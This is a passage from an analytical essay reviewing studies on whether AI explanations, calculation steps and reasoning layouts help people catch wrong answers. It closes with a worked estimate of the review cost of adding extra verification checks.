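Readers could have caught some wrong answers without clicking on anything. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. Agreement fell from 83.3% with consistent explanations to 69.7% with contradictory ones, so most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved.

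### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify a system's recommendation. If a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds. If it lists the features of a defendant that led it to predict another crime, the person learns something about the system but can't tell whether the prediction is right.

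Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did better, but they also did better when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves from published results, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Their argument still fits what Kim's participants did, since a fluent explanation gives a reader more to agree with but often nothing to check it against.

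*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to speed up checking. In the study, 162 people judged 15 answers about three science articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could see the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an explanation by a language model. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published averages.

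| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Seconds per wrong answer caught | 207 | 136 | 209 |

The three accuracies don't differ significantly, but people with the explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others. Their accuracy was similar because they rejected almost no right answers. The explanation took the least time per judgement, but no less time than the full article per error caught. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because people were told that a different AI would check the answer, when that AI was actually prompted to justify it.

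*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When a language model explained its answers, people agreed with 89.2% of the right ones but recovered from fewer than half (47.5%) of the wrong ones. Both rates were higher than with any other kind of help. People's accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer and 60% for the model alone. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test an explanation against the text.

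Readers who can't make these checks themselves may need to see arguments for and against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave hard science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The published scores imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only weakly, since seeing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. The groups were also small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

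In another of Fok and Weld's maze examples, the question is which of three exits is closest. Drawing only the path to the recommended exit helps little, because the reader still has to find the paths to the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, if an answer gives a ratio and names only the definition of debt it used, the reader has to think of the alternatives. Giving the ratio under each definition lets the reader see at once whether the choice matters.

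### Calculations and definitions beside the answer

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of showing calculations, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They built a chatbot for website data that links each number to the steps that produced it. A user who points at "31.30%" sees that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% put something in a basket and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

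In the second experiment, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. Some of these overstated a result, and others left out a filter, for example by presenting a figure for all ages as one for people aged 45 to 70.

| Shown with the statement | Right statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
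| Calculation steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

In the last row's group, the interface showed calculation steps but also marked the wrong statements and the conflicting step in red. The strong result therefore shows that readers believe a warning, which is useful to know for an audit report, but not that they can find an error in the steps on their own. The code is better evidence that they can, because it had no warnings and still lowered the ratings of wrong statements by 1.6 points, even though about half of that group had little or no programming experience.

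The layout of the reasoning also affects how well readers find errors. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people looked for planted errors in six formats of written reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound examples. With a plan followed by its execution, the format most people preferred, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound examples. The exact rates are uncertain because each person judged each format only once and some formats had errors in fewer subjects. Still, an auditor choosing a layout should test whether people find errors with it, as well as ask which one they prefer.

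A written calculation may not help readers much if they don't know the formula. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, medicine or physics. The physics question asked for the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons. The wrong version misstated Newton's second law as acceleration equals mass times force, then correctly multiplied 2 by 4 to get 8. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the right answer is 4 / 2 = 2.

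Across the three subjects, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Whether an answer was labeled high or low confidence affected the ratings about as much as whether it was right, even though the researchers assigned the labels regardless of correctness. Some people saw source icons, but only in a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources.

None of these experiments compares giving readers sources alone with giving them sources, calculations and definitions for the same answers. The physics example suggests that naming a rule isn't enough for a reader who can't tell that the rule is wrong, and no experiment seems to have tested whether a link to an authority or a list of alternatives would help. Nearly all the participants were members of the public or students, with no professional duty to get the answer right. An accountant or a pharmacist might check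 more, or might be too busy to do so.

### What the extra checks cost

Without such an experiment, the value of the extra checks depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clauses are wrong, 50 because of faulty evidence, 20 because of faulty reasoning and 30 because of faulty domain knowledge. Also suppose that each check passes 95% of the clauses without the kind of error it tests for and 20% of the clauses with it, independently of the other checks.

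| | Evidence check only | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses flagged | 88 | 210 |
| Wrong clauses among them | 43 | 82 |
| Wrong clauses that pass everything | 58 | 18 |

The two extra checks catch about 39 more errors and create 123 more flags, so a person has to review about three more clauses for each extra error caught. If each clause takes the 46 seconds that people in the study by Irons and colleagues took with a full article, the review takes less than two and a half minutes per extra error. A company filing would take longer, and a specialist's time costs more, but catching a wrong figure in a loan decision or a drug dose could easily justify the extra time and expense.

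The two extra checks help less if most errors are in the evidence. If 88 of the 100 errors are there, which is close to the share of data errors among the agents in *FinDeepIndicator*, the extra checks catch only 11 more errors and require nearly nine extra reviews for each one. An auditor can reduce the number of extra reviews by running each check only on the clauses that need it. For example, a clause that only copies a revenue figure doesn't need a formula check, and skipping that check avoids a possible false alarm.
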